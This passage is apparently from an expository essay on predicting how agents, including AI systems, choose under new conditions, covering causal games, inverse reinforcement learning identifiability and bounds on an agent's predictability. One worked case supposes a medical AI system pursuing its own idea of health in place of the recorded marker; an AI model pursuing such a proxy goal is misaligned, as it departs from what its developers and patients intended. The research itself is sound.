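Rust mentions a third case, in which a large American company temporarily offered its employees an incentive to retire. Structural models predicted the employees' response much more accurately than models that extended past patterns.

### When the procedure itself changes

BART gave commuters a new option, and PROGRESA changed what school was worth to families. In both cases the forecasters assumed that people would weigh their options as before. This was reasonable because the BART forecast was about the same population of commuters, and the PROGRESA experiment compared similar families from similar villages. The accuracy of these forecasts is therefore evidence that structural parameters can carry over to new circumstances, but not that they carry over to an agent that decides differently.

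*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides a notation that separates the two kinds of change. It takes a causal graph in which one or more agents make decisions, and gives every variable an extra parent for the mechanism that produces it. For a decision D, this parent is the agent's decision rule, Π_D. For any other variable V, it is Θ_V, which stands for the probabilities of V's values. Hammond and colleagues call the result a mechanised game. It also has arrows into the decision rules, because agents usually choose their rules based on how the world works and what other agents do.

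A rationality relation r_D lists the rules that an agent might adopt, given everything else in the game:

Π_D ∈ r_D(Θ, Π_others).

A rationality relation r_D is a precise way of writing down an agent's decision procedure. It can list more than one rule, because several may be equally good. For an agent that maximises expected utility, r_D contains the rules with the highest expected utility. Despite its name, a rationality relation can also describe an agent that settles for any rule close enough to the best, or one that acts at random.

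In Lucas's problem, Θ changes to some Θ* and r_D stays the same, so the new rule comes from r_D(Θ*, Π_others). When a new agent takes over, Θ stays the same and a different relation r*_D replaces r_D, so the new rule comes from r*_D(Θ, Π_others). *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) treats this replacement as an intervention in its own right, and proves that it and three other basic types, such as adding or removing a variable, are enough to build any causal intervention in a game.

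Structural parameters describe the agents' preferences and the world in which they act. A forecaster can put new circumstances into r_D and calculate the new rule as long as the procedure stays the same, but if it changes, the parameters of the old r_D may be irrelevant. *Econometric Causality* (Heckman, 2023) describes structural parameters as unaffected by some class of interventions, but "Not necessarily all interventions". Data on how people respond to taxes, prices and subsidies support claims about interventions of that kind, but may not support claims about replacing the people, which is a different kind of intervention.

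Suppose a firm's managers hand over its equipment purchases to software, in a country where a tax credit for equipment lasts for one year and then stops for five years on average. One program minimises costs and accounts for the government's policy. It responds to a difference of $13.10 per machine, as a well-informed manager would. A second program also minimises costs but treats every credit as permanent. It responds to a difference of only $2.90, so the first program's response is about 4.5 times as large. A third buys the same number of machines every year, regardless of the credit. Machines wear out at the same rate under all three programs, customers want the same products, and the first two programs have the same goal. The structural parameters are correct in each case, but they don't show which program the firm has installed.

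A forecaster who knows the new agent's decision procedure still needs some of the parameters estimated from the old agents' behaviour. Calculating what the first program will buy requires the wear on machines and the demand for the product, which belong to Θ and stay the same when the software replaces the managers. The managers' own preferences, which are hard to infer from their choices, matter only if the program shares them. If a travel app chose the fastest route for every commuter regardless of price, McFadden's estimate of how much people care about cost would not help predict its choices.

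### How other agents adapt to the new one

A new agent can also change what everyone around it does. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a hiring game based on a 1973 model by the economist Michael Spence. A worker is either diligent or lazy and decides whether to take a university degree. A firm uses an automated system whose input includes whether an applicant has a degree but not whether the applicant is diligent. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while taking a degree subtracts 1 if the worker is diligent and 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a diligent worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning away a diligent one.

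Suppose half the workers are diligent and the firm hires only graduates. A diligent worker gets 5 − 1 = 4 with a degree and a lazy one gets 5 − 2 = 3, while either gets 0 without one, so every worker takes a degree. The firm can't tell diligent workers from lazy ones, but it prefers to hire graduates because, on average, hiring one brings in 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 and turning one away loses 0.5. Neither side has a reason to change, so this is an equilibrium.

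Now the firm installs a system that hires everyone. Workers who know this get the full 5 without a degree, so none of them takes one. They have the same preferences as before and still choose whatever is best for them. But a model fitted to their past behaviour would predict that everyone takes a degree, and be wrong about every worker. The workers are like the firms in Lucas's example, except that their circumstances change because a new agent arrives.

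All the old applicants had degrees, so the hiring records would be the same whether the firm hired only graduates or hired everyone. But the workers' behaviour depends on what the firm would do with someone who has no degree.

The prediction also depends on whether the workers find out about the new hiring system. Hammond and colleagues call an intervention post-policy if the agents have settled on their decision rules without taking it into account, and pre-policy if they know about it when they choose. The distinction depends on what the agents know, rather than on the order of events. Workers keep taking degrees they don't need if the new hiring system is post-policy, but stop if it is pre-policy. Often only some of the agents know about an intervention, and Mishra and colleagues extend the theory to these cases. If 30% of the workers learn that the firm hires everyone, those 30% stop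 taking degrees and the rest continue.

Hammond and colleagues work out two other interventions, this time on the workers. In one, a worker has to take a degree, and the hiring system has no information that it was compulsory. In the other, a lottery sends half of all workers to university, and the firm knows this before setting its hiring rule. Degrees then carry no information about diligence, so the firm's best rule is to hire everyone. Workers get 5 minus an average degree cost of 0.75, which is 4.25. The outcome of the compulsory degree is harder to predict. If workers had been taking degrees, the system hires graduates and the worker gets 3.5 on average. But if nobody had been taking them, the system may have any rule for graduates, because it never has to assess one. If it rejects them, the worker gets no job and ends up with −1.5 on average, the cost of the degree.

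A new hiring system need not treat all applicants alike. Suppose it hires every graduate and picks 65% of the other applicants at random. A diligent worker gets 4 with a degree and 0.65 × 5 = 3.25 without one, so the diligent still go to university. A lazy worker would get 3 with a degree and also 3.25 without one, so the lazy stay away. Applying the same payoffs to each system gives these averages:

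| Hiring system | Do workers know its rule? | Who takes a degree | Firm's average payoff | Workers' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires only graduates | Yes | Everyone | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Hires everyone | No | Everyone | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Hires everyone | Yes | Nobody | 0.5 | 5 |
| Hires all graduates and 65% of others | Yes | Only the diligent | 0.85 | 3.625 |

A degree is proof of diligence in the last row, whereas in the first it was no evidence because everyone had one. The firm also earns more than before, but only because the system sticks to its rule. Once all the applicants without degrees are lazy, the firm would do better to turn them away. If it did, and workers expected it to, the lazy would go back to taking degrees and the firm's average payoff would fall to 0.5 again. Mishra and colleagues discuss this advantage as commitment. An agent can sometimes do better by binding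 itself to a rule that is not its best response to what others are doing, as long as the others know about it.

This complicates the earlier conclusion that a drug's effect carries over from the hospital's doctors to an AI system. That conclusion assumes that replacing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Hammond and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in games, because agents choose their rules in response to other mechanisms. Unlike the effect of a drug, the benefit of a degree in the hiring game depends on the firm's rule, and workers who know the rule respond to it. A selection diagram for a new hiring system therefore needs S nodes on both the system's decision and the workers' decision.

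A forecaster who knows every payoff and every agent's procedure may still be left with more than one prediction. Suppose the new system chooses the best hiring rule given what the workers do, and the workers choose what is best for them given the hiring rule. Hammond and colleagues find three kinds of equilibrium. In the first, everyone takes a degree, as in the original situation, and workers get 3.5 on average. In the second, nobody takes a degree, the firm hires applicants without one, and workers get 5 on average. In the third, half of the diligent workers and none of the lazy ones take a degree, the firm hires all graduates and 80% of the rest, and workers get 4 on average. Hammond and colleagues therefore answer a question about a game with a set of values, one for each equilibrium. Rust lists the existence of multiple equilibria among the limits of structural forecasting. To choose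 between the three, the forecaster needs to know what the workers and the new system expect of each other.

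## Inferring preferences and beliefs from another agent's choices

Developers often want a new agent to have the same preferences as the people whose choices were recorded. A route planner, for example, should weigh time against scenery as travellers do, but compare far more routes than any traveller could. To predict such an agent, a forecaster can infer people's preferences from their choices, then calculate what an agent with those preferences but a different decision procedure would do.

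The first step is to infer an agent's preferences from its choices, which machine-learning researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores what happens, and looks for behaviour that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. Economists do something similar with models of dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the two fields began separately and arrived at similar mathematics. Economists mainly use these methods to predict how people would respond to new policies, and machine-learning researchers use them to train new agents.

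In both fields, the forecaster has to assume how people's preferences lead to their choices. A method for predicting an agent with a new decision procedure therefore starts by assuming how the observed agents decide.

### What a choice frequency reveals

Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time. The usual assumption is the logit rule, McFadden's formula from the BART forecast, with each option's score equal to its utility u divided by a noise parameter σ. The odds of choosing A over B are then exp[(u_A − u_B)/σ], so

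(u_A − u_B)/σ = ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1.

The data determine only this ratio. The utilities could differ by 1 with σ = 1, or by 10 with σ = 10. The ratio is enough for some predictions. A target that always maximises the same utilities picks A every time, and one with half as much noise as the people picks it 88% of the time. But if a maximising target must pay a fee worth 2 units of utility for A, it picks A if the difference is 10 and B if it is 1.

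The source of the noise also matters. Rawat and Rust explain that in economists' models, people always choose what they like best, but their tastes vary in ways the observer can't see. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes instead that the agent has a direct preference for varying its choices. If the economists are right, the 27% who chose B preferred it at the time. With σ = 1 and u_B = 0, a target that always picks A for the whole group gives them an average utility of 1. A target that could see each person's current tastes would pick A only 73% of the time and give them an average of 1.31. Both targets try to maximise people's utilities, but only the second has all the information that people acted on.

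The data also fit people who tend to choose what they value less. Suppose B is worth 1 more than A, and people follow the logit rule with the signs of the utilities reversed. They still choose A 73% of the time, but a target that maximises their utilities picks B every time. Recording more choices between A and B would not distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same frequency.

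### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They represent a decision procedure as a planner p, a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π. Their theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with

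p(R) = π.

The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the policy π. So even knowing what someone would do in every situation rules out no reward function.

We can still predict the observed person despite this ambiguity, because every pair of planner and reward function that fits their policy makes the same predictions about them. But the pairs give different predictions for an agent that has the person's reward function and a different planner. Such an agent also can't avoid the problem by choosing a policy that does well under every reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier proof that, for any policy, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

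A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Consider a chess player who often loses through blunders. At least five explanations fit all the player's moves, and an agent that perfectly maximised the reward in each would play very differently:

| Explanation | Planner | Reward | What a maximiser does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to win but makes mistakes | Tries to win, with the player's typical errors | Winning | Plays to win |
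| Wants nothing | Makes the player's moves regardless of the reward | Always 0 | Has no reason to prefer any move |
| Wants to make exactly these moves | Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for the player's move, 0 for others | Copies the player, blunders included |
| Wants to avoid exactly these moves | Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the player's move, 0 for others | Makes any other move |
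| Wants to lose but gets it backwards | The first planner with the sign of the reward reversed | Losing | Plays to lose |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a planner and a reward fit the player's moves, applying the planner to the reward gives the player's policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. The three explanations in the middle of the table add only a few lines to the policy, so they are among the simplest. The last explanation only reverses two signs in the first, so it is about as simple.

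The first explanation may not be much longer in chess, where winning is easy to define. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a person's preferences and biases would need a lot of extra information. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of each such bias. This part of their argument is a conjecture, supported by many failed attempts to find a simple account. The rest of the argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the right answer is a single symbol. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

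Yet people judge each other's aims all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One such assumption is that people are more likely to choose something the more they value it, which implies that those who choose A 73% of the time prefer A. Few would dispute this for a simple choice, but people disagree about harder cases. In studies that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

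Another option is to examine how the agent computes its choices. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong poker hand, and Bob, who is betting confidently, can beat it only with four tens. Alice may call because she wants the money and thinks, judging by the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may call because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and thinks, judging by his confidence, that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, we could read its code to see whether it calls when it expects to win or when it expects to lose. But we would have to know that the quantity labelled as its chance of winning represents that chance, which is hard to establish for a human brain.

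### Rewards that fit the same choices

Even a forecaster who knows the source agents' planner can't fully determine their reward function from their behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows exactly which reward functions remain possible under the usual assumptions. For agents that follow the logit rule, or that maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by some combination of two changes.

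The first, potential shaping, moves reward between earlier and later times. If action a leads from state s to state s′, then

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ can be any function of the state, and the discount factor γ is the weight an agent gives to reward one period later. Suppose a student with γ = 0.5 prefers a one-year course to a job worth 4. The course may be dull but bring a benefit worth 10 the following year, or it may be enjoyable, worth 5 this year, and lead to nothing. Both are worth 5 to the student now. A less patient agent with γ = 0.3 would value the dull course at 3 and take the job, but would still take the enjoyable course.

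The other change, which Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average:

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)],

where S′ is the uncertain next state. Suppose a commuter can walk, which is worth 4 to her, or take a bus that is early half the time and late the rest. Three possible reward functions give the bus an average of 5, so her choices are the same under all of them. They make different predictions if the timetable changes:

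| Reward if early | Reward if late | Early 50% of the time | Early 51% of the time | Early 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 5.1 | 9 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 4.9 | 1 |
| −95 | 105 | 5 | 3 | −75 |

Neither change matters if the target has the same discount factor as the source agents and its actions have the same effects, because all the remaining reward functions then rank policies in the same order. But Skalse and Abate prove that if the effects differ at all, these data can't guarantee that the inferred reward leads to the right choices. In the last row of the table, a change of one percentage point is enough to make walking the better option. Skalse and Abate prove the same for the discount factor, except where actions make no difference to what happens next. These are worst-case results, and hardly anyone values being late at 105, but the commuter's choices don't rule it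 out.

A forecaster learns even less from the choices of perfect maximisers. If they always pick A from A, B and C, the forecaster can predict that another maximiser will pick A from the same three options, but not whether it would pick B or C if those were the only two.

An agent's false beliefs can also make its preferences hard to infer from its choices. Suppose a patient takes a drug whose side effects lower her utility by 4 units. She may value recovery at 10 and believe that the drug raises her chance of it by 50 percentage points, or value it at 6.25 and believe that the gain is 80 points. The expected benefit is 5 in both cases. If the true gain is 50 points, an AI system that knows this and shares her values would give her the drug in the first case but not in the second, where the expected benefit is about 3.1. Forecasters usually avoid this problem by assuming that people's beliefs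 are correct. Bellot and colleagues study the opposite case, where the utility is known but the agent's beliefs are not, and derive bounds on the agent's choices.

Skalse and Abate also ask how wrong a forecaster can be about the planner. Suppose the forecaster assumes the logit rule, but people actually follow some other rule that gives every action a positive probability. The inferred reward still leads to the right optimal policies if and only if people choose the best actions most often:

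argmax_a π(a | s) = argmax_a Q*(s, a),

where argmax_a means the action or actions with the highest value, and Q*(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The forecaster therefore doesn't need to know the exact form of the noise. But when this condition holds, a maximising target in the same environment simply does what the source agents do most often, so a count of their choices would predict it just as well.

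A new agent is harder to predict if it is also imperfect, because the forecaster must then rank the suboptimal policies as well as find the best one. In that case, inference that assumes logit choice is robust only to errors in the assumed amount of noise. A slightly wrong discount factor can lead to a very wrong reward function. A tiny error in the observed choice frequencies can too, although Skalse and Abate note that their proof of this relies on agents that are almost indifferent. If people chose A 51% of the time, an error of two percentage points could reverse the inferred preference. At 73%, the same error would change the inferred utility difference by only about a tenth.

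### Which differences in the new agent matter

A forecaster may not need to know the reward function if every reward function that fits the data gives the same prediction. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out when this happens, assuming that the forecaster knows the discount factor, the distribution of the noise and the effects of each action.

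With two actions and 100 states, there are 200 unknown payoffs but only 100 observed choice frequencies. If J is a reference action and u_a lists the payoffs of action a in every state, the data imply

u_a = M_a·u_J + b_a, with M_a = (I − γF_a)(I − γF_J)⁻¹.

Here, I is the identity matrix, F_a contains the probabilities of moving from each state to every other after action a, and b_a comes from the choice frequencies. The payoffs of J can be anything, and they determine all the others. This is the same freedom as in the example of the student's course.

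Now suppose that the target's payoffs for action a are H_a·u_a + g_a, where the forecaster knows H_a and g_a, and that M̃_a is the target's version of M_a. The source data determine the target's choices if and only if

H_a·M_a = M̃_a·H_J for every action a.

In words, the unknown payoffs of the reference action must cancel out. The condition has these consequences:

| How the target differs from the source agents | Do the source data determine its choices? |
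|---|---|
| It has a different, known distribution of noise | Yes |
| It receives known extra payments or pays known fees | Yes |
| It lacks one of the actions | Yes, if its other actions have the same effects as before |
| Its payoffs differ by different percentages for different actions | No |
| It has a different discount factor, or its actions have different effects | Only if M_a stays the same for every action |
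| It has an additional action | Only if the action's payoffs and effects are suitable combinations of those of existing actions |

The first row is encouraging for a forecaster whose new agent chooses more consistently than people do. The row on new actions requires a stricter version of what McFadden did when he scored the train by its time and cost. The conditions are easier to meet when choices don't affect the future, because the discount factor and the effects of actions on later states don't matter.

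Economists often set some unknown payoff to zero. In a model of firms that enter and leave a market, they may assume that staying in business has no fixed cost. Staying then looks more profitable than it is, so the estimated entry costs and resale values must be higher to explain the same behaviour. The model still fits the data perfectly, but if the government offers to pay a percentage of entry costs, it overstates the value of the subsidy and wrongly predicts that firms will enter and leave repeatedly to collect it.

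Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same problem in Scott's 2013 model of American farmland, which assumed that some of the costs of switching between crops and other uses were zero. When they added data on land prices, a statistical test rejected that assumption. The original and revised models made the same prediction about how farmers would respond to a lasting change in crop returns, as the theory implies. But when replanting became more expensive, as it would under a fertiliser tax, the two models predicted changes in opposite directions.

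Data that don't determine a single answer may still narrow the possible answers. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues) shows how to predict outcomes such as a policy's average effect on welfare by calculating the full range of values that fit the data.

### Narrowing the possibilities

Observing the same agents in several environments rules out some reward functions. Suppose the commuter's bus becomes early 90% of the time, and her choices show that it is now worth 9 to her. If e and l are her rewards for being early and late, then

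0.5e + 0.5l = 5 and 0.9e + 0.1l = 9,

so e = 10 and l = 0. This requires that she knows the timetable and that her preferences and planner haven't changed. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 paper by Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch that shows how to combine environments in this way for agents that value randomness.

Agents with different decision procedures can also help the forecaster, who must know those procedures and know that the agents have the same preferences. If a less patient student, with γ = 0.3, also prefers the course to the job, the course can't be the dull one. In the example of A and B, a single choice by an agent known to maximise the same utilities reveals which option is better. The forecaster can then use the 73% from the noisier people to work out how large the difference in utility is compared with their noise.

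Observing an agent in more environments does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Someone who tends to choose what they value less may do so in every environment, and a planner that ignores rewards can fit any behaviour in any number of environments. The forecaster must know one agent's decision procedure from some other source. Rohin Shah and others tried to learn the planner from data in a separate step but, according to Skalse and Abate, concluded that this has significant practical difficulties.

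Assumptions about the form of the reward can partly substitute for extra data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that if a firm's payoff is assumed to be a fixed cost plus a known function of market conditions with unknown weights, the data can usually determine how the firm would respond to more volatile demand, which they usually can't do otherwise. The prediction is then reliable only to the extent that the assumption is accurate.

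### Using learned rewards in a new agent

Learned rewards can work well in a new agent. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) accurately inferred the preferences of simulated agents that did not act optimally. The policies they computed from the inferred preferences served the agents' actual preferences significantly better than the agents' own behaviour did.

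The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers used 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, which captures how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16% to 24% worldwide.

This case is favourable because the route planner recommends trips on the same roads to the same kinds of travellers. Suppose a delivery robot used the reward function learned from cyclists. Cyclists avoid hills partly because climbing is tiring, but their routes may not show whether they dislike the hills themselves or the tiredness. The distinction doesn't matter when recommending a route to another cyclist. But the robot doesn't get tired, so it should avoid hills only if the reward function penalises the hills themselves.

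## How far past behaviour fixes choices in a new environment

A forecaster who knows exactly what a new agent wants may still be unable to predict its choices, because they also depend on what it believes. Bellot and colleagues work out how much a forecaster can infer about an agent that has a known goal and always picks the action it believes is best. The forecaster has records of what followed each action in one environment and wants to predict what the agent will do in another.

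They describe the agent's beliefs as an internal causal model, M̂, which is a set of equations like models A and B in the earlier medical example. The model only has to match the agent's behaviour, and they make no claim about how the agent works inside. If Y is the agent's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, then in circumstances c the agent picks the decision d with the highest value of

E_M̂[Y | do(d), c].

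This is the causal version of expected utility, calculated with the agent's own probabilities. Records of the real world reveal nothing about those probabilities unless something connects the two. Bellot and colleagues therefore assume that the agent is grounded in the environment where the records come from:

P_M̂(v | do(d)) = P(v | do(d)) for every decision d,

where v stands for the values of all the recorded variables. A grounded medical system is right about how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery follows each treatment. That is plausible if it learned by trying the treatments there and seeing the results. But it may still be wrong about what would happen if something else changed a patient's blood pressure.

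### Seeing, doing and imagining

The medical system has in effect run experiments with the treatments, but it has only observed blood pressure. This difference matters because of the causal hierarchy theorem, set out in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2022). The theorem concerns three layers of questions: what one would see, what would happen if one intervened, and what would have happened in a particular case if things had gone differently. For almost all causal models, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions in the layer above it unanswered. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows that, without causal assumptions, complete knowledge of the first layer always leaves some questions in the second unanswered.

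The hospital records that made a helpful drug look harmful show the gap between seeing and doing. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues give an example that also shows the gap between doing and imagining. In it, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug saves all of them, but everyone else who takes it dies. Doctors mostly give it to people with hypertension, which only resistant patients have. An experiment would show that 25% of patients survive if everyone takes the drug and 40% if nobody does. But it could not show what share of the patients who died after doctors left them untreated would have lived with the drug (about 2%), because nobody can go back and treat them.

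### When a forecaster can rule out a choice

The preference gap between two decisions is how much better the agent expects one to turn out than the other in the new environment:

Δ(d over d*) = E_M̂[Y | do(d)] − E_M̂[Y | do(d*)].

The forecaster doesn't know M̂, but can find the smallest gap among all the models that fit the records. If that gap is above zero, the agent prefers d to d* whichever of these models it has, so the forecaster can rule out d*. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if a forecaster can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains. The two are equivalent when there are two treatments, but with ten, weak predictability might mean ruling out just one, which could be enough if that one is dangerous.

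Their Theorem 1 covers an intervention that fixes some variable Z at a value z, as the second drug in the medical example fixes blood pressure. For each decision d, let a_d be the share of recorded cases that had both z and the agent's current circumstances c, let m_d be the average utility in those cases, and let b_d be the share of cases without z. The forecaster can rule out d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

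m_d · a_d / (a_d + b_d) > (m_d* · a_d* + b_d*) / (a_d* + b_d*).

The left side is the worst case for d and the right side is the best case for d*. Fixing Z at the value a patient already had changes nothing for that patient, so the recorded results still hold. Nobody knows how the other patients would respond, so we calculate the two cases as if d failed for all of them and d* worked for all of them.

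In the medical example, 40% of ordinary patients have Z = 1. Treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 for half. The other 60% are the three types that nobody has seen with Z = 1. For patients on the second drug, the system may value treatment 1 at anything from 0.4 to 1, and treatment 0 at anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The smallest gap in favour of treatment 1 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the smallest gap in favour of treatment 0 is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both are negative, so the forecaster can't rule out either treatment. Models A and B both lie within these ranges, and model B is the worst case for treatment 1.

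Whenever the condition fails, Bellot and colleagues can construct two models that both fit the records but lead to opposite preferences, so a better analysis of the same records would not help.

The condition is simpler when the agent has no other information and its decisions don't affect Z. If a share p of ordinary patients have Z = z, the forecaster can then rule out the worse treatment only if the success rates among those patients differ by more than 1/p − 1. When p is half or less, this threshold is at least 1, and success rates can't differ by more than 1, so the records can never rule out a treatment. With the success rates in the example, p would have to be more than two thirds. With p = 0.9, a difference of 12 percentage points is enough. The agent's choice after an intervention is therefore easiest to predict when the intervention gives everyone the value of Z that most patients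 already had.

Extra information about a patient can make the system harder to predict. Suppose 90% of ordinary patients have Z = 1, with the same success rates of 100% for treatment 1 and 50% for treatment 0. The worst case for treatment 1 is then 0.9 and the best case for treatment 0 is 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, so the system will choose treatment 1. Now suppose it also sees whether a patient has a headache, as 20% of those with Z = 1 do. The second drug might give headaches to all of the other 10%, whose responses nobody has seen, and they would then make up a large part of the headache group. For patients with headaches, the worst case for treatment 1 is therefore 0.18/0.28 ≈ 0.64 and the best case for treatment 0 is 0.19/0.28 ≈ 0.68, so either treatment could be better and we can't predict which one the system will choose.

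### Adding environments and describing the change

A forecaster can do better if the agent is grounded in several environments where part of the change has already happened. Suppose new patients will take two extra drugs, one that fixes blood pressure and one that fixes heart rate. Each is already normal in 80% of ordinary patients, independently of the other, so both are normal in 64%. Among patients with both normal, one treatment's success rate is 40 percentage points higher than the other's. To predict the agent's choice from ordinary patients alone, the forecaster would need a difference of more than 1/0.64 − 1, or 56 points. But on a ward where everyone already takes the blood pressure drug, both are normal in 80% of patients, and a difference of more than 25 points is enough. If the agent is grounded on that ward and the success rates are the same there, the forecaster can predict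 its choice. Theorem 2 gives the general formula, which can take the worst case for one decision from one environment and the best case for another decision from a different environment.

Often the forecaster knows that something will change but not how. A hospital might know only that blood pressure has different causes in the region where it wants to use the system. Theorem 3 shows that if the system also has no more information than this, the forecaster can't rule out any decision. The smallest gap between any two decisions is −1, the lowest possible value, whatever the records contain. The patients with Z = 1 in the new region might all be people whose response to the treatments nobody has observed.

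According to Theorem 4, data about the new circumstances can restore some predictability, provided the agent has them too. Suppose the system moves to older patients, 90% of whom have Z = 1, compared with 40% of those in the records. The remaining 10% might be the people for whom treatment 1 was known to work, so the forecaster has to allow for losing that evidence. The smallest gap in favour of treatment 1 becomes 1 − 1.4/0.9, or about −0.56, which is better than −1 but worse than the −0.4 for a drug that gives everyone Z = 1. For treatment 0, the formula still gives −1. Bellot and colleagues note that this bound isn't tight, so an agent may be predictable even where the formula doesn't show it.

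### Looser assumptions about the agent

Real systems have slightly wrong beliefs, and their goals may not exactly match what their developers measured. Bellot and colleagues recalculate the medical example to account for both problems. To allow for wrong beliefs, they let the system's probabilities differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, and use random sampling to search for the smallest gaps.

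In the paper's next case, the system pursues its own idea of health instead of the recorded marker of disease. The forecaster knows only that when the marker is good, the system also counts the patient as healthy at least 90% of the time. Treatment 1's known successes therefore fall from 0.4 to 0.36. The system might see treatment 0's known failures as successes, so they no longer count against it. The smallest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 is then 0.36 − 1 = −0.64.

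| Situation | Smallest gap in favour of treatment 1 | Smallest gap in favour of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Second drug, exact grounding | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Second drug, beliefs slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Second drug, system pursues a proxy goal | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Older patients, 90% with Z = 1 | −0.56 | −1 |
| Unspecified change in blood pressure | −1 | −1 |

If the agent also overlooks small differences in utility, the forecaster can rule out a decision only when the smallest gap is large enough for the agent to notice.

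Causal knowledge can make a system's choice easier to predict. If no hidden factor linked blood pressure to recovery, patients who had Z = 1 because of the drug would respond like those who had it naturally. A system that knew this would value treatment 1 at 1 and treatment 0 at 0.5, so the forecaster could predict its choice with certainty. Bellot and colleagues show that weaker assumptions of this kind also tighten the bounds.

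Even in the original environment, behaviour cannot reveal some of a system's beliefs. One definition of fairness asks whether a person would have done equally well as a member of another group, which is a question from the third layer of the hierarchy, about what would have happened. Bellot and colleagues prove that the range of answers a system might believe always has a width of 1, so its behaviour can never show that it considers its decisions fair, or even nearly fair. Behaviour constrains beliefs about harm more tightly. In the medical example, the system may believe that choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 prevents no patients from recovering, or that it prevents up to 40% of them from recovering.

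### Agents that do well under many changes

An earlier theorem by two of the same researchers seems to support the opposite conclusion. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, and that a forecaster can recover the model from the agent's decisions.

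The method is to find the point where the agent's choice changes. Suppose a diagnostic system scores 1 for correctly labelling a patient as infected or not infected. A forecaster tells it that an accident has infected a share s of patients, chosen at random. If the system believes that a share p of the others are infected, it should label an unexamined patient as infected once s + (1 − s)p exceeds 0.5. If it switches at s = 0.375, then p must be 0.2. The forecaster can also tell it that a drug has removed everyone's fever. A system that believes infection causes fever will expect as many infections as before, while one that believes fever causes infection will expect fewer.

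*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains that an agent has to know how the causes of an outcome work to keep control of that outcome when they change. To cope with changes in the causes of those causes, it has to know about them too, and so on back through everything that affects the outcome.

Richens and Everitt assume that the forecaster knows the agent's utility function, that the agent is told what has changed, and that its decision doesn't alter the variables it is judged on. The theorem also excludes rare, finely balanced environments. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their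 environment, such as a robot that moves things around a factory.

The two theorems are compatible because the forecasters have different data. Bellot and colleagues' forecaster has never seen the medical system treat anyone on the second drug. Richens and Everitt's forecaster can ask what the agent would do under every change in a large set, including changes like this one, and a single answer would rule out model A or model B. Recovering an agent's causal model therefore cannot replace testing the agent in new conditions, because the method depends on those tests. Once the forecaster has the model, though, they can use it to predict what the agent would do with a different goal.

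The robustness theorem also lets a forecaster predict the medical system's choice by studying patients on the second drug instead of the system, if there is good reason to believe that the system does well with those patients. If a trial finds that treatment 1 works for 80% of them and treatment 0 for 20%, a system that always makes the best decision for such patients will choose treatment 1. But good results with ordinary patients don't justify believing that the system does well with patients on the second drug, because models A and B do equally well with ordinary patients.

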